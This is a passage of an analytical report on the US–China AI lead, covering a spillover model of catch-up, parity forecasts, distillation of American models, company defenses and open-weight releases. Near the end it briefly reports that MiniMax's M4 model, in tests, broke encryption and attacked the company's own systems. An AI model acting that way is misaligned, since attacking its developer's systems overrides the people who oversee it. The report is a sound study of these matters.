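| 0.50 | 9.0 months | 10.2 months | 11.3 months | 12 months |
| 0.43 | 9.4 months | 11.0 months | 12.7 months | 14 months |
| 0.25 | 10.8 months | 13.7 months | 17.7 months | 24 months |
| 0 | 13 months | 19 months | 31 months | no limit |

A low spillover rate *s* makes the lead longer, but the lead also takes longer to reach its full length. For the lead to reach 12 months by the end of 2028, two years from now and the year of Anthropic's scenarios, *s* would have to fall immediately by almost 60%, to about 0.36. Even ending spillover completely would not produce a 24-month lead by then.

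Chhabra says distillation has halved the American lead. If that is true of the steady lag, distillation accounts for half of all spillover, and ending it would lower *s* from 0.86 to 0.43. The lag would reach 11 months after two years and 12 months after almost three. So even if Chhabra is right and Washington could stop all distillation tomorrow, the lead would probably reach only the bottom of Anthropic's range by the end of 2028.

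### Starting from the latest gap

These calculations start from the average gap, but the latest gap is different. In Epoch's September 2026 scores, Claude Fable 5 was 5.2 points ahead of Kimi K3. If that gap were steady and *u* were 7, the spillover rate would be 1.36, and a 12-month lead would require cutting that rate by 63%. If all spillover ended, a 12-month lead would take 15 months to develop, and a 24-month lead would take more than three years.

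By November the gap had widened to between about 12 and 16.7 points, depending on how much Chinese models had improved since Kimi K3. A steady 12-month lead corresponds to 14 points, so the gap may already be that large. The backward-looking lag was still only five to nine months because American models had gained the most recent points unusually fast.

Whether such a gap lasts depends on whether the American gains were a one-time jump or a permanent increase in pace. After a jump, the follower in the model improves faster for a while because it has more to learn. With *u* = 7 and *s* = 0.86, half of the extra gap disappears in about ten months. A gap of 16.7 points would shrink to 11.8 after a year and eventually return to 8.2.

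There is some evidence of a permanent change. Epoch's trend line, extended to 9 November, predicts a frontier score of about 168, with a 90% interval that reaches 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. One such score could be luck, and it comes from a later edition of the index. Several more such scores would suggest that *r* is no longer 14.

The model can also be used to estimate how long a leader could pause AI progress to work on safety. If American progress stopped completely, a follower that was seven months behind and had not relied on copying would catch up in seven months. It would need almost ten months with *u* = 7 and *s* = 0.86, and about 13 months with *u* = 3.5 and *s* = 1.29. The more the follower depends on copying, the longer the leader can pause, provided nobody steals the leader's unreleased models.

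### Steady, growing, closing and reversed leads

Whether a lead lasts depends mainly on how the follower's unaided pace, *u*, compares with the leader's pace, *r*. If *u* is lower, spillover can shrink the gap but never close it. Even a spillover rate of 5, almost six times the value assumed above, would leave a lag of just over a month if *u* were 7.

The lag settles at a fixed length if *r*, *u* and *s* stay constant and *s* is above zero. It keeps growing only if learning stops completely or conditions keep shifting in the leader's favor. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, but observers would have trouble telling whether that growth would continue or level off, because a lag that eventually settles at 14 months also grows for years.

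Full catch-up requires *u* to equal *r*, and overtaking requires it to be higher, because a follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy. The American frontier rose by only 6 points a year before reasoning models, so a follower with an unaided pace of 7 would eventually have overtaken it without copying anything. A follower could also overtake by finding a new approach that the leader doesn't have. The former leader would then learn from the new one, which would make the new lead hard to keep too.

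The model leaves out several things that could matter more than its exact numbers. It assumes that learning grows in proportion to the gap, however wide the gap becomes. A company with too few chips may be unable to use most of what it sees in a much stronger AI model, so the gap could grow faster than predicted. Theft of an AI model's weights would close most of the gap in a day, which no spillover rate can represent. AI that speeds up AI research could raise *r*, *u* or both.

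### When will a Chinese model match Mythos Preview?

scaling01's analysis of July 2026 contains the most detailed public forecasts. It extends the national trend and the trends of two Chinese companies, and measures lags from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Trend | Central date | 90% interval | Central lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese record-setters | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 | 11 months |
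| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 8.6 months |
| Zhipu | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 | 8.8 months |

The company forecasts give earlier dates mainly because each follows one fast-improving developer. Moonshot was gaining 13.8 ECI points a year and Zhipu 16.2. As scaling01 acknowledged, looking only at the two fastest companies favors those whose risky bets paid off. But a country needs only one company to succeed, so the national trend may underestimate its pace.

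Epoch's later scores hardly change the forecast. They put Kimi K3 1.8 points above scaling01's estimate, but Fable 5's score also rose by about 2.5 points. Mythos Preview has no official score. If its score rose as much as Fable 5's, a successor to Kimi K3 would still reach that level in late December at Moonshot's pace.

All three dates assume that Chinese developers keep improving at their past pace, and so keep learning from American models as before. In the leader-follower model, if all spillover had stopped on the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Chinese developers improving unaided at 7 points a year would not have matched Mythos Preview until June 2027, about 14 months after it appeared. At 3.5 points a year, they would have taken until April 2028, or two years. The forecasts cannot show whether Anthropic's policies would work, because they assume nobody has adopted them.

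In cybersecurity, the skill for which Mythos Preview is best known, a Chinese model has already come close to it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a widely read blog, quotes results from a September test by Anthropic's own security researchers. On 100 randomly selected tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded. The test came less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

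GLM-5.3 was further behind the newer Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, where it scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On another test, which measured finding vulnerabilities, it did slightly better, with 84.5% against 83.8%. Zhipu reported these results itself.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also found a shrinking lag. It puts leading open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In the model's terms, the drop in the midpoint from eight months to five and a half means that *s* rose by about 45%, or that *u* rose relative to *r*. For the lead to grow to 12 months, *s* would have to fall, or *u* would have to fall relative to *r*.

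### Forecasts of parity and overtaking

In June 2026, shortly after the release of Claude Fable 5, Elon Musk predicted that China would "probably" have a comparable model in the first quarter of 2027, a lag of seven to ten months. Jie Tang, the founder of Zhipu, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says that China will have a Fable 5-class AI model* (2026). Both men run companies that compete with Anthropic.

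Kimi K3 made Tang's forecast look more plausible, because it scored only 5.2 points below Fable 5. To close that gap by New Year's Day, China would have to gain 11 points a year, slightly less than the 12 that Chinese record-setters averaged between DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. To close it by the end of March, China would need only 7 points a year. Willison reported that in October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1. This supports Tang's forecast on that index, though not necessarily on the ECI.

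scaling01 also extended the trends on the Artificial Analysis index, where the result was much more favorable to China. Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027, and Chinese models would pass American ones late that year. On the ECI, the lines never crossed.

Trend lines that cross are weak evidence that China will overtake the United States. A straight line through Chinese scores assumes that China keeps its pace even after the gap has closed. If part of that pace comes from learning, that part fades as the gap shrinks, and the Chinese line bends before it reaches the American one. The lines would actually cross only if *u* were higher than *r*. The gap on the index's revised tests also grew from 12 points to 18 during the autumn, which is further evidence against the forecast.

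### How earlier forecasts fared

*State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) made the best-known prediction of a Chinese lead. The report, published in October 2025, said that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard, such as LMArena or Artificial Analysis, within 12 months.

A year later, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction a "hit" because Kimi K3 had reached first place on Arena's web-development ranking in July. That grade is generous. Before the grading, State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead* had required the result to cover broad capability and last through routine leaderboard updates, and had ruled out a win on a "narrow subtask". Building web pages is a narrow task, and the grading page notes that Kimi K3 did not lead overall.

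Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer to meeting the stricter standard, but the prediction still narrowly failed. When Moonshot released the model on 23 October, it ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index with 55 points, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. It fell to twelfth after the index was overhauled. The report has graded 69 predictions since 2018 and counts 48% of them as correct.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus have done well on a less ambitious question. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved "yes" in May 2024, and the community had given that outcome a probability of 83%. Their related question asked when a Chinese model would first use roughly a tenth of GPT-4's training compute, and the community predicted a date five weeks too late. Both questions resolved on the same day, so they are probably not independent successes.

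Another Metaculus forecast is close to 12 months, but it concerns compute rather than capability. In *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023), Metaculus asked how long China would take to follow the West in completing a training run of 10^26 arithmetic operations, about five times as many as GPT-4's training used. The median answer of 14 forecasters was 11.6 months, with half of the probability between 6.6 and 16.1 months. Metaculus stopped taking forecasts in January 2025 and has not yet resolved the question.

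A lag in training compute can be much longer than the lag in capability. Chinese developers matched GPT-4 on the ECI at about the time they first used a tenth of its training compute, partly because methods had improved since GPT-4. That improvement is one of the things *s* represents. Even if China reaches 10^26 operations one year later than the West, its models may be less than a year behind.

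Broader forecasts are harder to grade. Recorded Future (2025) expected the race to tighten, with China a close second and its models possibly ahead at times or in some sectors. Kimi K3's success in web development fits that description. But the race did not obviously tighten, because the lag on the ECI in 2026 was not clearly shorter than the three to six months Recorded Future had estimated.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in November 2025 that China was "going to win the AI race". *Is China about to win the AI race* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he soon softened this to China being "nanoseconds behind". Huang gave no date or measure by which to test his prediction, and Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China.

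A better test is Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025), a forecasting question about the American lead, in months, on several benchmarks on 1 January 2027. It should resolve the following June. It compares the United States with every other country, so the answers cannot exceed the lead over China on the same benchmarks.

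## How much does distillation help a rival catch up?

Distillation reduces the data, experiments and computing power a follower needs. In controlled tests, small models have learned most of a stronger model's mathematical skill from its written solutions. Nobody has measured how many months distillation takes off the American lead. China did much of its catching up before the large distillation campaigns that the US government describes, though distillation may have helped it keep pace once American progress sped up.

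### How a student model learns from a teacher

Researchers call the stronger model the "teacher" and the model being trained the "student". In the simplest method, a developer collects the teacher's answers to many questions and trains the student to predict them word by word. On hard problems, the teacher's written reasoning is more useful for training than the answer alone.

The original distillation method, from 2015, used the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. If a teacher gives three words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the student learns more from those numbers than from the one word the teacher picked. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough of these probabilities. Outsiders therefore usually train on text alone.

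A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its developer strengthens behavior that earned a reward. The teacher can write the tasks or grade the student's attempts.

Distillation mainly saves a rival money on data. American developers pay experts in mathematics, medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, says copying a model gives much of the same quality for far less money and trouble. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distills models. Copying also lets a rival skip some failed experiments, because the copied model's answers show what the rival's own training should aim for.

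A rival that uses distillation still needs compute. In reinforcement learning, the student model has to train on its own attempts, because another model's attempts are a poor substitute, and generating its own attempts takes most of the computing power. The student also can't copy a skill that the teacher model never displays, for instance because a filter blocks the answers.

### What controlled experiments show

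In an early study, distillation worked much better for copying one skill than for copying a model's abilities in general. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models had mostly copied its style. On a test of factual questions, training on a broad set of ChatGPT conversations lowered the largest model's score from 20% to 15%, while training on questions like those in the test raised it to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%.

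Reasoning turned out to transfer well through distillation. For its R1 paper (2025), DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. It also trained a model the same size as one of these by reinforcement learning alone, which allows a direct comparison.

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, own reinforcement learning | 47% | 55% | 40% |
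| 32 billion parameters, distilled from R1 | 73% | 62% | 57% |
| R1, the teacher, 671 billion parameters | 80% | 72% | 66% |

On every test, DeepSeek's distilled model scored within ten points of a teacher model 20 times its size and higher than the model trained without a teacher. But DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current frontier might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

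A student model may need surprisingly few examples. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained one on only 1,000 problems with solutions written by a Gemini model. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they made it reason for longer, compared with the teacher's 60%. However, the test has only 30 questions, and the student had presumably learned most of the mathematics before this training.

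Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models (2025) measured how much compute distillation saves compared with reinforcement learning. A small model already trained on a larger model's outputs scored 55% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 68% using 17,920 GPU hours (a GPU is the usual kind of AI chip), while further distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74% using 1,800. This form of distillation used the larger model's probabilities for every word the small model wrote. A company can easily get these from its own model or an open-weight one, but generally can't get them from Claude or GPT.

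A student can also pass its teacher if its developer throws out the wrong answers, combines several teachers, or adds reinforcement learning afterward. Claude Sonnet was at one time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly, according to Interconnects, because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well. Nathan Lambert says in *How distillation is used today* that open research projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers and that a smaller one often works better. If so, restricting access to the newest American model would protect the US lead less than one might expect.

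All of these student models were far smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The experiments show that distillation can work very well, but not how much it adds to a model already near the frontier.

### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the think tank SCSP.

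The last column of the table extends a rough estimate from Interconnects, which assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Tokens, rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe answers | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision | 34 to 85 billion |
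| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks | 290 to 720 billion |

The counts come from Anthropic, and no outsider has verified them. They also leave out any distillation that Anthropic didn't detect or that targeted other American companies.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models' reasoning after R1 came out, and again in February 2026, according to The Next Web. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, but didn't name the company behind it.

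The US government has gone further than the companies. In a joint advisory from September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese developers of distillation and call it the "critical core" of their work. The advisory contains at least one mistake. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither had been released by then, and R1 came out in January 2025. Those two US models could only have helped with later updates to V3.

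The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have mattered, since Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days later. Both could be right. A company can collect data quickly. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Five weeks might be enough to refine a skill such as web design, but it is hardly enough to build a frontier model.

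DeepSeek denied part of the charge when *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025, telling the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages it used to train the underlying model included text from OpenAI's systems.

Beijing called the accusations baseless and the American threats "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Its officials were milder in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that they defended distillation as a standard technique at a July meeting in Chengdu. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific.

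Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one paper from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. So there is little doubt that Chinese companies distill American models, but there is disagreement about how much it helps them.

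### How large is the effect?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said distillation was one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The copied text goes mainly into the later stages of training, which use much less data than the earlier ones. Sceptics often point out that the volumes are small next to a full training set. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even Alibaba's total in the table would be less than 5% of that. Interconnects instead compares the estimates with the 20 billion tokens of worked examples used to train Olmo 3, an American open model. By that standard MiniMax collected a great deal, but DeepSeek collected very little, and Interconnects expects its 150,000 exchanges to have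 had a negligible effect.

The amount of training data is a poor guide to the benefit, though, as *s1* showed with 1,000 problems. A few thousand examples can help a lot when a model is learning something new. By 2026 DeepSeek had been building reasoning models for over a year, so it had probably already made the easy gains.

Comparing the Chinese companies doesn't establish how much distillation helps. MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot did, but Moonshot had China's highest ECI score in July. If companies got most of their ability from copying, those that copied more should do better, unless some also copied models that Anthropic can't monitor.

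The timing is a bigger problem for the official's claim. SCSP reads the ECI gap off Epoch AI's chart as roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The gap was already down to about 4 points by June 2024. The security agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing happened before them, and the gap then grew while they were under way. Chinese developers may have copied earlier without anyone recording it. American progress also more than doubled in pace after September 2024, so distillation may have kept China from falling much further behind, even if it didn't cause the initial narrowing.

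Beren thinks distillation helps only a little, because copied examples mostly give a model a starting point and the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks with answers a computer can check. DeepSeek showed in the R1 paper that a model can do without that starting point. R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning without any example solutions, went from 16% to 71% on AIME 2024, while the full R1 reached 80%. Lambert agrees that distillation matters less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

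Some evidence goes against this view. Yang Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), gave models many attempts at each problem. Reinforcement learning made a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but given enough attempts, the version without this training solved more problems. Distillation, by contrast, added new abilities. The study used fairly small models and much less reinforcement learning than frontier developers now use, so its findings may no longer hold for the best models.

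Kimi K3's cybersecurity results were weak. The Decoder suggests that the model learned coding and agent tasks from Claude's answers but could not learn advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block those answers. But Kimi K3 also did badly on the hardest FrontierMath problems, and no filter stops Claude from doing mathematics. Moonshot may have put less work into both cybersecurity and advanced mathematics.

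Zhipu's GLM-5.3 weakens the inference further, because it came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. If the filters worked, Zhipu must have taught the skill another way. Reinforcement learning is a likely method, because a computer can check whether an exploit works.

Some of what looks like distillation may come from training data that rivals bought. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, says American firms sell training data to Chinese developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found the same in a joint investigation with the House committee on China. Test scores can't distinguish a model trained on Claude's outputs from one trained on data from the same kind of experts who taught Claude, and a ban on distillation would stop only the former.

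If American companies cut off access, Beren expects Chinese developers to hire experts at home. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts a "temporary setback" that would hurt independent start-ups more than large technology companies, which have their own data. This is only a partial answer to Anthropic, because even a temporary setback of six months would roughly double the lead that Chhabra described. To keep the lead at that length, though, American companies would have to make each new advance equally hard to copy.

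Chhabra's claim that distillation has halved the lead is therefore possible, but it looks high. Rivals did most of their catching up before the known distillation campaigns, and reinforcement learning now accounts for more of the progress. An effect of zero is just as hard to believe, given the results with smaller models and the trouble that companies short of chips have taken to get Claude's answers. Distillation seems most likely to save a rival a few months, and it probably saves more time on new skills than on general ability.

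### What Washington and the companies have done

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on distillation on 23 April 2026. The office told agencies to share intelligence with American developers, help them improve their defenses and look for ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The memorandum imposed no sanctions. In it, the office also conceded that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Defense One (2026) reported.

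In July Michael Kratsios, who had signed the memorandum, accused Moonshot of copying Fable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that he distinguished covert, large-scale copying from legitimate distillation, which he called vital to open innovation. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had still not put any company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation.

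A stronger bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), would have the government investigate such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow it to sanction them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week after its introduction in April. The Center for Data Innovation supports the idea in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), but objects that the bill defines the offense too broadly by relying on violations of companies' terms of service. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that members of both parties proposed a milder bill in October, which calls for federal guidance on the problem.

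Most of the practical defenses come from the companies. OpenAI hid most of its models' reasoning from the start, and Google later hid Gemini's. Anthropic looks for suspicious patterns of use and shares what it finds with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

Zhou describes stronger measures that Anthropic introduced in October 2026. They restrict changes to a conversation's history, keep older models from reading newer ones' reasoning, and cut off or charge suspected distillers. Anthropic said the measures had reduced the amount of extractable reasoning by 90 to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

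This is the best available figure on whether a defense works, but it comes from the company and measures text, not the effect on Chinese models. Distillers may have switched to other American models, as Anthropic warned they would unless its competitors adopted similar defenses. The defensive measures also cannot explain why the American lead grew in the autumn. The Chinese models on sale by early December had probably learned from data that their developers collected before October, and American scores were rising unusually fast. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic says, the effect of these measures should start to appear in Chinese models released in 2027.

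### Selling a model without giving it away

A company that never let anyone use its best model would be safe from distillation, but it would have no revenue from that model to pay for chips. The distillers themselves bring in little revenue. At Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million output tokens, even the highest estimates of token use by all four companies add up to less than $30 million. The defenses are expensive because they affect other customers.

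Anthropic built hidden safeguards into Claude Fable 5 that altered the model's answers when it suspected distillation. In June, the company apologized after researchers objected that unannounced changes could distort their evaluations, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026). It now sends suspicious requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Visible safeguards are fairer to customers but easier for a distiller to test. Three months after the apology, the security agencies recommended a similar approach to Anthropic's original one, in which American companies would subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

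Anthropic acknowledges that the October measures also reduce its revenue and disrupt some legitimate users, although it says its detection system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of cases. Its help page warns that software that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten it, may need adjustment.

Restricted release, as with Mythos Preview, offers more protection. A company could also keep its best model inside its own products and stop selling direct access to other developers. Interconnects doubts that any leading company will do this soon, because selling access is too important to the business. Customers who lose access can switch to other models, including cheap Chinese ones.

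Competition among American companies makes withholding a model even harder. Withholding protects a capability only until another company sells an equally good model, and OpenAI matched Claude Fable 5.2 within weeks.

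## How do open-weight releases and the movement of know-how shorten a lead?

An open-weight release gives a finished model to everyone with the chips to run it, and the developer can't take it back. In 2026, anyone who could run these models was within about four to seven months of the best closed models, whose weights are private. Published papers, employees who change jobs and the news that something works also help rivals build their own models. Theft of an American model's weights could immediately end the lead that model provided.

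### Why a release is permanent

AISI points out that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to ban users, improve filters or withdraw the model. Anyone can copy the weights, run them unmonitored, and train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

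Too many copies of open-weight models exist for a recall to work. Alibaba's models had more than three billion downloads in six months, according to Rai (2026), and other developers have made over 300,000 modified versions of them.

An open release limits the leader's advantage over every country at once. If the best open model is five months behind the frontier, a country with no AI developers is also five months behind in the AI it can use, provided it has enough chips, though it may be many years behind in its ability to build such a model. People with ordinary computers aren't far behind either, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year.

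An American company could end a 12-month lead over China by releasing the weights of its best model. OpenAI's release of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 posed no such risk, because Alibaba had released a higher-scoring Qwen model 11 days earlier. In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, gpt-oss-120b had 140.8 points, five fewer than the Qwen model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

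Epoch AI has measured this lag several times.

| Published | Models or period | Test | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Models up to 2024 | Separate benchmarks | 5 to 22 months |
| October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3.5 months |
| May 2026 | January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Leading models | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |

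Ben Cottier and colleagues summarized the results of their 2024 study as a lag of about a year. The later estimate of three and a half months isn't directly comparable, because it used a different scale and a looser definition of catching up. Epoch AI gave that estimate a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the four months measured in 2026 don't show that the lag has grown.

The 2026 study found a four-month lag and an average gap of eight ECI points. At 14 points a year, eight points would equal almost seven months of progress. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI defined a match between an open model and a closed one. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted a match if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of those calculations. An open model can therefore match a closed one while its actual score is several points lower,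 an allowance that the eight-point gap doesn't include. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

Some of the remaining month comes from how Epoch measures the lag. It counts from the release of the next stronger closed model, which is often later than the date the trend line passed the open model's score. For Kimi K3, Epoch's method gave 4.4 months and the trend line gave 5.1.

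Six or seven months is therefore a fairer figure than four to compare with Anthropic's 12 months. Even that may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies don't always release their best models.

Kimi K3 is open-weight, so its lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months in July 2026 was also the lag of open models, apart from the days between its announcement and the release of its weights. The upper limit of about nine months in November applies to open models too.

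Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, twice its 2025 figure for open models. The figures differ partly because the one for open models again uses a looser definition of a match, and partly because the best open model was American for some of 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, and no closed model pulled ahead until OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

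### American products on Chinese models

The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that in August 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored 58. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cybersecurity when it was released.

Three years earlier, Chinese developers were the ones borrowing. Yi-34B, the best Chinese model of 2023, used the architecture of Meta's open-weight Llama.

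By March 2026 an American company was building on a Chinese model. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A user found Kimi's name in the model's identifier, and Anysphere confirmed the connection. Lee Robinson, an Anysphere employee, said about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Anysphere's own training.

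Borrowing of this kind hardly lengthens the American lead. Kimi K2.5 was about six ECI points behind the best American models when it came out, so it helped a smaller American company get closer to OpenAI and Anthropic but did not advance the frontier. A published Chinese method could advance the frontier if the leading American companies adopted it.

### Are Chinese developers closing their models?

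In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported that Alibaba and Zhipu were offering new models only through their own services. They did this mainly to earn money for chips, which free models don't bring in. Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI but only about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu. According to Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?*, the Qwen team's leader had left the role as Alibaba began to expect commercial results from the team as well as downloads. Qwen3.7-Max, which *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* described as the smartest Chinese language model of its time, stayed closed.

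A shortage of chips can also be a reason to release a model's weights. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computers to serve them. Releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

In August Alibaba partly reversed course and released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had done so for its top line of models. The free version handles only text and has a shorter context window than the paid one. Companies that earn more than $50 million a year from hosting it or building coding assistants on it need a separate license. Alibaba didn't publish a technical report with the weights, so rivals got little explanation of how the model was made.

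The Chinese government has moved toward controlling AI exports without banning open releases. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would exempt anything already public and simplify licensing for open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that within a week of the proposal, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

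In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance openness and security. It could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, so officials evidently found the risk acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, but thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets might. If so, China may keep its models open only while they aren't very dangerous, and close them as they approach the frontier.

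DeepSeek's new policy already works somewhat like that. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that since 3 December the company has compared each new model with the best open and closed ones in four areas of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open one can be released under standard procedures. A model at or above that level needs extra safeguards, tests without filters and approval from an ethics committee. If it also matches the leading closed models in any of the four areas, DeepSeek will release the weights only after finding a sufficient margin of safety.

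This policy restrains DeepSeek mainly when it is ahead of other open developers. If Moonshot releases a more dangerous model first, DeepSeek's model is compared with that one and can be released with less scrutiny. The committee is also largely internal. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that its members come from DeepSeek's management, product, legal and other teams, with outside experts joining when necessary.

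MiniMax removed some abilities from the public version of M4, a model already on the market, and is offering them only to selected Chinese research institutions (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, 8 December). MiniMax said that in its tests the model had broken modern encryption schemes and attacked the company's own systems.

### What closing would do to the lag

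Suppose a Chinese company starts selling access to a model five months after an equally good American model goes on sale, and releases the weights three months later. China's lag is five months, and the lag of open models is eight. If the company had kept the model to itself, China's measured lag would have been longer, even though China would have been just as capable. Anyone who tests only the public version of MiniMax-M4 will underestimate China's ability in the same way.

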